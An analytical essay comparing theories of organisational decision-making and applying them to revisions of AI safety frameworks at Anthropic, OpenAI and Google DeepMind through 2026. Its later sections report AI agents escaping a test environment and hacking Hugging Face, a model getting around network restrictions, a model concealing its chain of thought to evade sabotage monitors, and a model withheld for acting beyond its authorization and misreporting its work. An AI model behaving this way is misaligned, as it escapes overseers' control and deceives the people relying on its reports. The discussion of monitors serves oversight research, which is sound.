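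Bendor and Hammond also complained that Allison's two alternatives to the rational-actor model are hard to tell apart. One is about organisational routines and the other about political bargaining, but Allison mentions coalitions and conflicting goals in the first, and incremental decisions and limited attention in the second. They called the bargaining model an "analytical kitchen sink" with so many variables, including the players' personalities, that it couldn't explain even one case well. David Welch made a related criticism in 1992. According to Hoyt's summary in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* (2000), Allison allows for so many influences on a person's position that nobody can predict when their organisation's interests will be decisive.

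### How Allison's defenders replied

Allison and Morton Halperin had already begun to combine the two models in a 1972 article. According to Michaud's *Graham Allison et le paradigme bureaucratique* (1996), they treated routines as one of the constraints on the political game, for instance because routines affect which options and information reach the players. This plausibly describes most organisations, but Bendor and Hammond thought it was probably a mistake to merge the models before their assumptions were clear. A combined theory would also be of little use here, because it could explain both Company A and Company B without showing which process mattered more.

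In the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow rejected the idea that a person's job fully determines the position they take, and claimed only that it has a strong influence. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the new edition still left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

Hoyt's answer was to limit the theory to cases where it has a chance of working. A group must make the decision, no member can be powerful enough to settle it alone, and the members must disagree. By this standard the missile crisis was a poor choice of example, because Kennedy made the decision himself and missed much of the group's debate. (He spent one of its main days on a campaign trip to Connecticut.)

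An ordinary release at OpenAI doesn't clearly meet Hoyt's conditions either, since the chief executive can approve it alone. The bargaining view should explain decisions better when a company needs someone else's agreement, as OpenAI did when it negotiated with Microsoft in 2019. It may also apply to a release that staff could obstruct by refusing to work on it. Before using the view to explain a decision, one should therefore establish who could have stopped it.

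### The garbage can model

Some release decisions may be neither drift nor a bargain. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed another possibility in "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" (1972). They had been at the University of California, Irvine, while it searched for a new dean. The search committee chose none of the candidates, and the head of the committee became dean.

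Cohen, March and Olsen wrote about organisations whose goals are unclear, whose members don't fully understand how their own work produces results, and where different people attend different meetings. They argued that problems, solutions and participants arrive more or less independently there, so a solution may exist for months before anyone finds a problem for it. They compared a decision meeting to a garbage can into which people throw whatever they have with them.

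A decision can then solve the problem, but often doesn't. People may decide quickly, before anyone has raised the problem, or only after it has moved to another meeting. In the paper's computer simulations, most decisions did not resolve problems, and important decisions resolved them less often than unimportant ones.

In a release decision of this kind, a developer might hold its launch meeting while the researcher who is worried about the model's knowledge of biology is travelling, so nobody mentions biology. The group adopts an engineer's tool for detecting hijacked accounts as a safeguard because it is ready. Someone raises a concern about cyberattacks, but the others agree that it belongs in next month's review of the safety framework. The model launches two days later with a safeguard against a risk that nobody had ranked highly.

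This differs from bargaining because nobody traded anything, and from drift because nobody compared the model with the previous one. If the meeting had been on Wednesday, the biologist might have attended and the launch might have been delayed by a month. Such a company's records would show attendance changing from meeting to meeting, safeguards older than the risks they supposedly address, and the same concern passed from one meeting to another. Its standards would sometimes loosen and sometimes, by accident, tighten.

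The garbage can model is a useful warning against assuming that a hidden plan or a power struggle lies behind every odd decision. It probably fits new and fast-growing teams better than a company with a fixed review procedure, since a procedure determines who must attend and what they must discuss. But it is easy to overuse, because almost any confusing decision can seem to fit the model if you don't know the reasons for it.

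### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug regulation has better data on rushed decisions, because a regulator has approved hundreds of products and later safety problems are on record. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the FDA aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. In "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals then clustered shortly before the deadlines. They compared the later safety record of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of drugs approved at other times.

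The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied that some of the study's data were wrong and that the agency's own records didn't support the study's conclusion. In a 2012 article, Carpenter and other colleagues again reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. The association is therefore suggestive but contested. It could also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but in that case drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems.

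If the deadline did cause the problems, the result favours the bargaining view somewhat over the incremental view. The deadlines came from a settlement in which the companies paid for quicker decisions, while some of the harm fell on patients. The effect is also tied to a date, whereas drift would show up as a gradual decline over many approvals. But the study measured outcomes, so it can't show whether reviewers knew they were accepting more risk. The garbage can model would also predict bad decisions near a deadline, since people have to decide even if they haven't dealt with the problem.

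A similar study of AI would compare the number of safeguard failures later found in models released just before an announced launch date with the number found in other models. It would be much weaker because there are far fewer frontier models than drugs, and developers set their own launch dates and can move them when a test goes badly.

### Why the public record is misleading

Outsiders learn about AI releases mostly from company announcements and leaks, and both sources tend to be biased towards particular explanations. In announcements, companies give their official reasons, usually a test result and the safeguards that followed from it, and rarely mention that two executives disagreed or that a team wanted another month. Someone who relied on announcements alone would think the rule account was right nearly every time.

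Leaks make the bargaining view look better supported than it is. People who lost an argument or left the company in anger are more likely to talk to journalists, and they naturally describe what happened as a fight. For example, the sources on the Superalignment team's missing computing power mostly sympathised with the team.

Drift leaves the fewest traces because people don't announce or leak a change they haven't noticed. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's drift because a disaster led to an investigation that opened the agency's files. Such investigations usually happen only after a disaster, so the absence of reported drift at an AI company is very weak evidence that there has been none.

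### Records that would help

Minutes of release meetings would be the most direct evidence of what people knew. They should record who was present, what each person recommended, and what changed after an objection. A safety team dropping its objection an hour after getting more staff suggests a bargain, while people only ever comparing a model with its predecessor suggests drift. But people write careful minutes when they expect outsiders to read them, and may have the real argument somewhere else.

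A log of exceptions would be harder to tidy up afterwards, if staff fill it in at the time. Each entry would record which requirement was set aside, why, who approved the exception, and when it expires. Repeated renewals, like those of NASA's launch waivers, would suggest that the exception has become normal practice. A cluster of exceptions for one large customer would suggest bargaining.

Drafts of a safety framework would show where its vague phrases came from, and dated test schedules would show whether the company changed its practice or the text first. A company could keep these records confidential for a few years, and they would still be useful to historians and investigators.

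Full records alone wouldn't settle which view is right. Hoyt notes that Zelikow had worked on transcribing Kennedy's White House tapes, which added much material to the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*. Bernstein still contends that the book doesn't explain the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers are more likely to learn something from an AI company's files if they first write down what each view predicts.

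Embedded evaluators, outside specialists working inside a company, could see some of this evidence as it is produced. OpenAI's access agreements with four outside firms are a step toward this. Evaluators could learn how long tests really last, how staff interpret a term like "substantial help", and whether monitoring works as described. They will learn much less about talks between executives and investors unless they get access to those too. They may also have to keep what they find confidential, and after a year or two inside a company, they could get used to its standards.

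The audit duties in Illinois and New York could add evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. How much they reveal will depend on what auditors can see and must publish. Auditors who compare a company's conduct only with its current framework could find skipped tests and unauthorised exceptions, but they would miss requirements the company had already removed. To catch those, they would also have to compare current practice with earlier editions of the framework and ask why each requirement was removed.

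## Changes to the written commitments from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's editions are the easiest to compare because it publishes every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a log of the changes. On the incremental view, a company changes its text late, to match what staff already do. Some of Anthropic's edits fit this view well. The biggest one, in February 2026, does not, because Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause before ever having to act on it.

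### Anthropic's pledge and the early edits

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, required stronger protection against theft of a model's weights and against its use for chemical and biological weapons. If a model was about to need safeguards that Anthropic couldn't yet provide, the company would stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

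The pledge always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. This exception was much broader, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not list it among the "most notable" changes of October 2024.

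On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the first edition by October 2024:

- Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced some placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step.
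- Tests in one area weren't designed to show that a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, as the policy demanded.

In three of these four cases, Anthropic changed the text. It extended the deadline to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about the tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Here the text clearly followed practice. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had made staff favour frequent tests over thorough ones, which is plausible, and a delay of three days is minor. But a company that learns from its breaches mainly that it needs "more flexibility", one of the two lessons Anthropic drew, will find its next edition easier to comply with whether or not its tests have improved. (The other lesson was to track its compliance better.)

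Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, just before it first had to meet that standard. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's reason for the change was that people seeking a weapon would more likely trick the released model than steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. This reason concerns the risk, so it is consistent with the rule account. The timing still suggests that Anthropic may have found the original standard too hard to meet. To rule that out, outsiders would need to know how well its security could resist insiders.

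### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was having trouble ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said this judgment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

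Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one and dropped the duty to write an affirmative case. It also removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

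In return, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and some internal ones and explains why the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on how Anthropic compares with its rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it doesn't consider hard commitments.

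Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe. Both cases apply only to "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's July 2026 definition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is doubling the pace of progress. In the company's example, more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a year, for ninefold progress overall. At double that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

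### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. First, it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the results were no longer evidence that the risk was low, but they didn't establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they end. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was not currently possible.

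Underneath these reasons is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Whether a pause would make things worse depends partly on what customers do. As a simplified example, suppose that each customer causes an expected harm of $h$ with the careful developer's model and $k$ with a rival's. If a share $s$ of the careful developer's customers would switch to the rival after a pause, the pause increases total harm only if

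$$s \cdot k > h$$

If the rival's model is twice as dangerous, a pause increases the harm in this example only if more than half of the customers switch. If the two models are equally dangerous, a pause can't increase the harm. The formula leaves out the lost safety research, which is a large part of Anthropic's argument. It also leaves out the chance that a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act, which Williams and Freund think was one of the main benefits of the old pledge.

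### Critics and defenders

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He also thanks the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep those promises. In a follow-up post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

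Williams and Freund reacted badly at first, then became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had left the pledge in its policy and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. They therefore prefer an honest, weaker promise to a strong one that the company wouldn't keep.

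They worry mainly that other companies will cite Anthropic when weakening their own frameworks, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Such a promise wouldn't depend on rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left it out.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* points to another possible influence, an ultimatum from US defense secretary Pete Hegseth. On the day version 3.0 came out, he gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But these limits concern surveillance and autonomous weapons, and belong to Anthropic's usage policies rather than the policy that version 3.0 revised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the new goals to 19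 February, so the company had prepared at least part of the package before the ultimatum.

### How well the three accounts explain version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy looks like a deliberate change rather than gradual drift. Anthropic knowingly gave up a major commitment in a single decision, explained why, and left its existing safeguards in place, so the text changed before practice did. The best evidence that the change was gradual is the exception for rivals, which covered only an extreme emergency in 2023, was widened to any unsafe rival in 2024, and became the policy's main principle in 2026. The 2026 change therefore looks smaller when compared with the 2024 edition than with the first.

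The rule account holds only if the reasons for the change are new evidence about the risk. The trouble with thresholds counts as such evidence, but uncertainty usually calls for more caution, and Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The other reasons, which concern politics and feasibility, legitimately affect whether one company's pause would do any good, but they don't make a model less dangerous. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it expected a situation in which its pause would leave the world less safe, but it conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

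Replacing a duty to stop with duties to report looks like a compromise, which fits the bargaining view. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. People probably find it easier to drop a promise they didn't make. Still, none of this shows that supporters of the pledge inside the company resisted the change or won the reporting duties in return. Drafts and minutes from early 2026 could show whether they did.

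### Later editions and a pause without a pledge

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The April revision clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July, the policy began to require Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. Anthropic noted that its previous report already did this, so written commitments can follow practice when they become stricter, too.

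The July edition also narrowed the threshold for automated research. Even if AI greatly sped up Anthropic's work, this would not count as doubling the pace of progress if something else slowed the work and the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic argues that a constant trend gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. But under this change, the company could come to depend heavily on AI systems for research without triggering its strictest duties, as long as they did not replace its whole research staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the policy changes since the previous report, which makes such edits easier to find.

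Non-binding goals have had some effect. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting around its chemical and biological filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. In October 2026 it declared the goal met, based on its own comparison.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused, although it had dropped its pledge to do so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will use the extra six weeks to strengthen security and move technical staff to safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people and may extend the delay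 if it isn't satisfied by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary.

Eleven days before the announcement, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The AI-written article doesn't specify which part, so it is poor evidence that the policy caused the pause.

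The pause is evidence against critics' prediction that Anthropic would do nothing that interfered much with its business. Amodei called the delays costly, and Anthropic had just gone public, so one might have expected impatient investors to prevent them. But the listing was already complete, and a string of industry incidents had made caution more popular. The bargaining view could explain either a pause or the lack of one unless someone establishes what the investors wanted beforehand. Without a written pledge, outsiders also have no standard for judging whether Anthropic resumes too early.

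### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if this rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the rating was high or lower. Under the April 2025 edition, OpenAI judges capability and safeguards separately. Both editions let OpenAI release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards were good enough, so this change alone didn't clearly weaken the framework.

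The new clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release loosened the framework more clearly. But OpenAI strengthened its safeguards that June, when its models approached the High threshold in biology and the framework faced its first demanding test.

Google DeepMind had also warned, in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework (first published in May 2024), that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By April 2025, all three companies had said in their frameworks that some of their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. They faced the same competition, which could explain this without a separate bargain inside each company.

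OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its April 2025 edition and left it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. Either the companies read the evidence very differently, or something besides the evidence influenced at least one of the decisions. In September, Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

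OpenAI announced its next rewrite on 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and tests had suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company said most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI had already been monitoring all use of Astra with tools since 7 August. The monitoring uses classifiers that sample every token (the small pieces of text a model processes) and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI also made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

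OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 thresholds in late October, so any rewritten thresholds had apparently not taken effect by then. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. If the report is correct, the bargaining view predicts a weaker text, because the people with most reason to defend strict wording would have lost their place in the company. The monitoring rules alone are not enough to test this prediction, because the break-in gave everyone at OpenAI a reason to want them.

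### The European Union's postponement

The European Union also loosened rules shortly before they took effect, but it had to negotiate the change in public view. Most of the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament and the member states adopted their own positions and then agreed on a final text, known as the Omnibus.

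The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The postponement and the unrelated bans look like a bargain. The parties' opening positions are on record, but they held the final talks behind closed doors.

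The delay has little direct effect on the release of frontier models, because the Act covers general-purpose models separately, but it offers a useful comparison of procedure. The Commission couldn't postpone the duties on its own, whereas a change proposed by Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer needs only the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and judges the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although they are the ones in operation for the most capable systems.

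### Did text or practice change first?

The table sets out the main changes. Its last two columns are partly inferences from the timing.

| Change | Old duty | New duty | Direction | Stated reason | About to bind? | Had practice moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every 3 months | Every 6 months | Looser | Frequent tests were less thorough | Already did | Yes, one round was late |
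| Anthropic, October 2024 | Relax safeguards only in an extreme emergency | May relax them if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Looser | None in the changelog | Within months | No sign of it |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect weights from most insiders | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders excluded | Looser | Insider theft adds little risk | Within days | Unknown |
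| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Looser | One company's pause may not reduce overall risk | Possibly, at the next levels | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Affirmative case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Regular Risk Reports | Looser on proof, stricter on reporting | Thresholds were ambiguous | Probably | Yes, on reporting |
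| Anthropic, April 2026 | Outside review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | The Trust can also request one | Stricter | None in the changelog | No | Partly, pilots had begun |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | Looser | Secrecy in a growing company | Already did | Unknown |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for rivals' conduct | May relax safeguards if a rival releases without comparable ones | Looser | Rivals may be less careful | Within months | No |
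| OpenAI, April 2025 | Track persuasion as a severe risk | Handle it under other policies | Looser | Other policies suit it better | Not clearly | Unknown |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | No specific duty to monitor every token | Compulsory for training its most capable models | Stricter | The framework no longer fitted its systems | New duty | Yes, for Astra |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety review before outside release | Also before some large-scale internal use | Stricter | Internal use can be dangerous too | Not clearly | Unknown |
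| European Union, July 2026 | High-risk duties from August 2026 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Looser | Standards weren't ready | Within days | No, the duties had not begun |

The incremental view best explains changes to routine work, such as how often to test and what to report. Staff changed how they worked, and the company then changed the text. The view is worse at explaining changes to expensive duties that had not yet taken effect, because there was no existing practice to write down. The companies and the European Union loosened several of these duties shortly before the duties became binding.

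That timing fits the bargaining view, because people have more reason to fight a duty when they are about to have to meet it. A more innocent explanation is that a company examines a duty most closely at that point, and may only then discover that it is badly written. Under the rule account, the correction would be acceptable if the company showed that the old wording failed to reduce the risk.

A waiting period would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic can currently publish a new edition as late as the day it takes effect. If a looser edition applied only to models trained after its publication, the company could still correct its mistakes, but the old terms would still apply to the model that prompted the change.

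## How one threshold was applied to OpenAI's Astra models

From August to November 2026, OpenAI rated at least five models Critical in cybersecurity, apparently without changing the threshold's wording. If the threshold became stricter or looser during those months, it was because the company applied it differently.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards during development as well as at release for models that reach Critical, its higher threshold. The chief executive makes the final decision, but OpenAI did not disclose in its August and September announcements who made each decision or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

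### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that no human directed the attack.

As part of the test procedure, OpenAI ran these agents without the production safeguards it uses for the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company later concluded from its own tests that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. It also hadn't monitored every internal run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it thought carried the highest risk.

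The Preparedness Framework apparently didn't require more. It required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI hadn't yet given any model that rating. The failure could therefore happen without OpenAI weakening a commitment, because the commitment didn't cover this case.

It is disputed whether OpenAI staff had learned to tolerate warning signs. California sued the company on 16 November, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of agents escaping before the attack. The case resembles what Vaughan found at NASA if staff saw the signs and let them pass, but if nobody saw them, the problem was poor monitoring rather than a gradual loosening of standards.

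California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, the cause was pressure more than drift. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem.

Lemieux and Abouzeid, both at Georgetown University, compare the incident with several theories of deviance and accidents, including Vaughan's and Rasmussen's. They take two remedies from the work on organisations: escalation, which means getting a warning to someone who can act on it, and "safeguard parity", which means equal safeguards for internal and public use. They claim only that the theories fit the record, because outsiders know only about incidents that someone noticed and disclosed.

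### August: a threshold Astra might have crossed

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It announced this the next day and added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The framework calls for a broader halt, with no further development until the company has specified its safeguards. OpenAI let other Astra work continue, although it was still defining the new requirements in the following weeks.

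A defender of OpenAI could argue that no halt was due because the company hadn't yet established that Astra was Critical. A stricter reader could argue that it had turned "halt development" into "halt the parts that aren't secure enough". The text doesn't settle this because it doesn't define how complete the specification must be before work can resume. Reinterpreting a term can weaken a commitment without changing its wording, though here OpenAI was also adding protections at great expense.

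The government doesn't seem to have asked for the delay. A White House official says in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI informed the administration voluntarily. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. But Congress was applying pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed security incidents.

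On 18 August, the day it announced the rewrite of its framework, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

The cause of the two-week pause matters for judging the rival accounts. If the threshold caused it, OpenAI was applying its written rule, but if the break-in did, the pause fits the incremental view, which expects standards to tighten after an accident. OpenAI gave both reasons on 18 August and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote that the pause had followed the incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure.

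Some of the other measures are easier to attribute. OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet immediately after the break-in, before it had the worrying results on Astra, so the break-in clearly caused that change. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use once it thought the model might be Critical. This is the clearest case in 2026 of the written threshold changing what the company did.

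The new monitoring also shifted the burden of proof onto staff. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. Barkett and colleagues recommend applying the same burden of proof to releases.

### The Critical rating and the release of GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

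OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. It considered whether criminals could misuse Astra to cause severe harm, and whether Astra could cause such harm through actions nobody had asked for. In tests of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

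These are big improvements, and OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It went from "cannot rule out" to "sufficient" in 25 days. But it only compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 91.5% met a standard OpenAI had set beforehand or was just the best result it could get.

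OpenAI began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems, and warned that false alarms could interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported a problem with one of the safeguards. OpenAI's monitors detect misbehaviour partly from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. GPT-6 Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

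OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released a model that it considered less likely to misbehave, knowing that misbehaviour would be harder to detect. That may have been a reasonable trade, but the framework has no rule for how much less likely misbehaviour must be to justify making it harder to detect.

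### The eleven-day stop in September

On 20 September, a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on an account OpenAI published in November, says the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

In August, OpenAI described new controls designed so that compromising a single workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet. A month later, a network misconfiguration apparently made internet access possible anyway. OpenAI responded by cutting off live internet access from its frontier training environments.

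Stopping was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards during development of a Critical model, although it is unclear from the reports whether the model that escaped had that rating. The stop was also broader than the August pause of reinforcement learning, even though this incident seems to have done less harm. OpenAI may have become more cautious, or it may have been alarmed that its new controls failed so soon.

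Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising this disadvantage, because it is asking for shared rules that would also bind its rivals. But the claim is plausible, since a company that stops training for 11 days loses time that its competitors don't.

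### Three explanations for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, eight days after this incident. It said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users (Bloomberg, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision publicly, and Altman called it a normal one, but neither statement shows who made it.

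Outside researchers welcomed the decision but wanted to know more about it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asks for independent oversight and a way to determine how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, says that OpenAI was right to withhold a model that hadn't met its safety threshold. But OpenAI has no published threshold for whether a model stays within scope or reports honestly.

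OpenAI might still have been applying a rule, because its framework covers more than capabilities. On 1 September the company had said that models as capable as Astra need a very high standard of alignment, meaning that they reliably behave as intended. A Critical model that takes unauthorized actions could therefore fail the safeguard requirement without crossing any new capability threshold.

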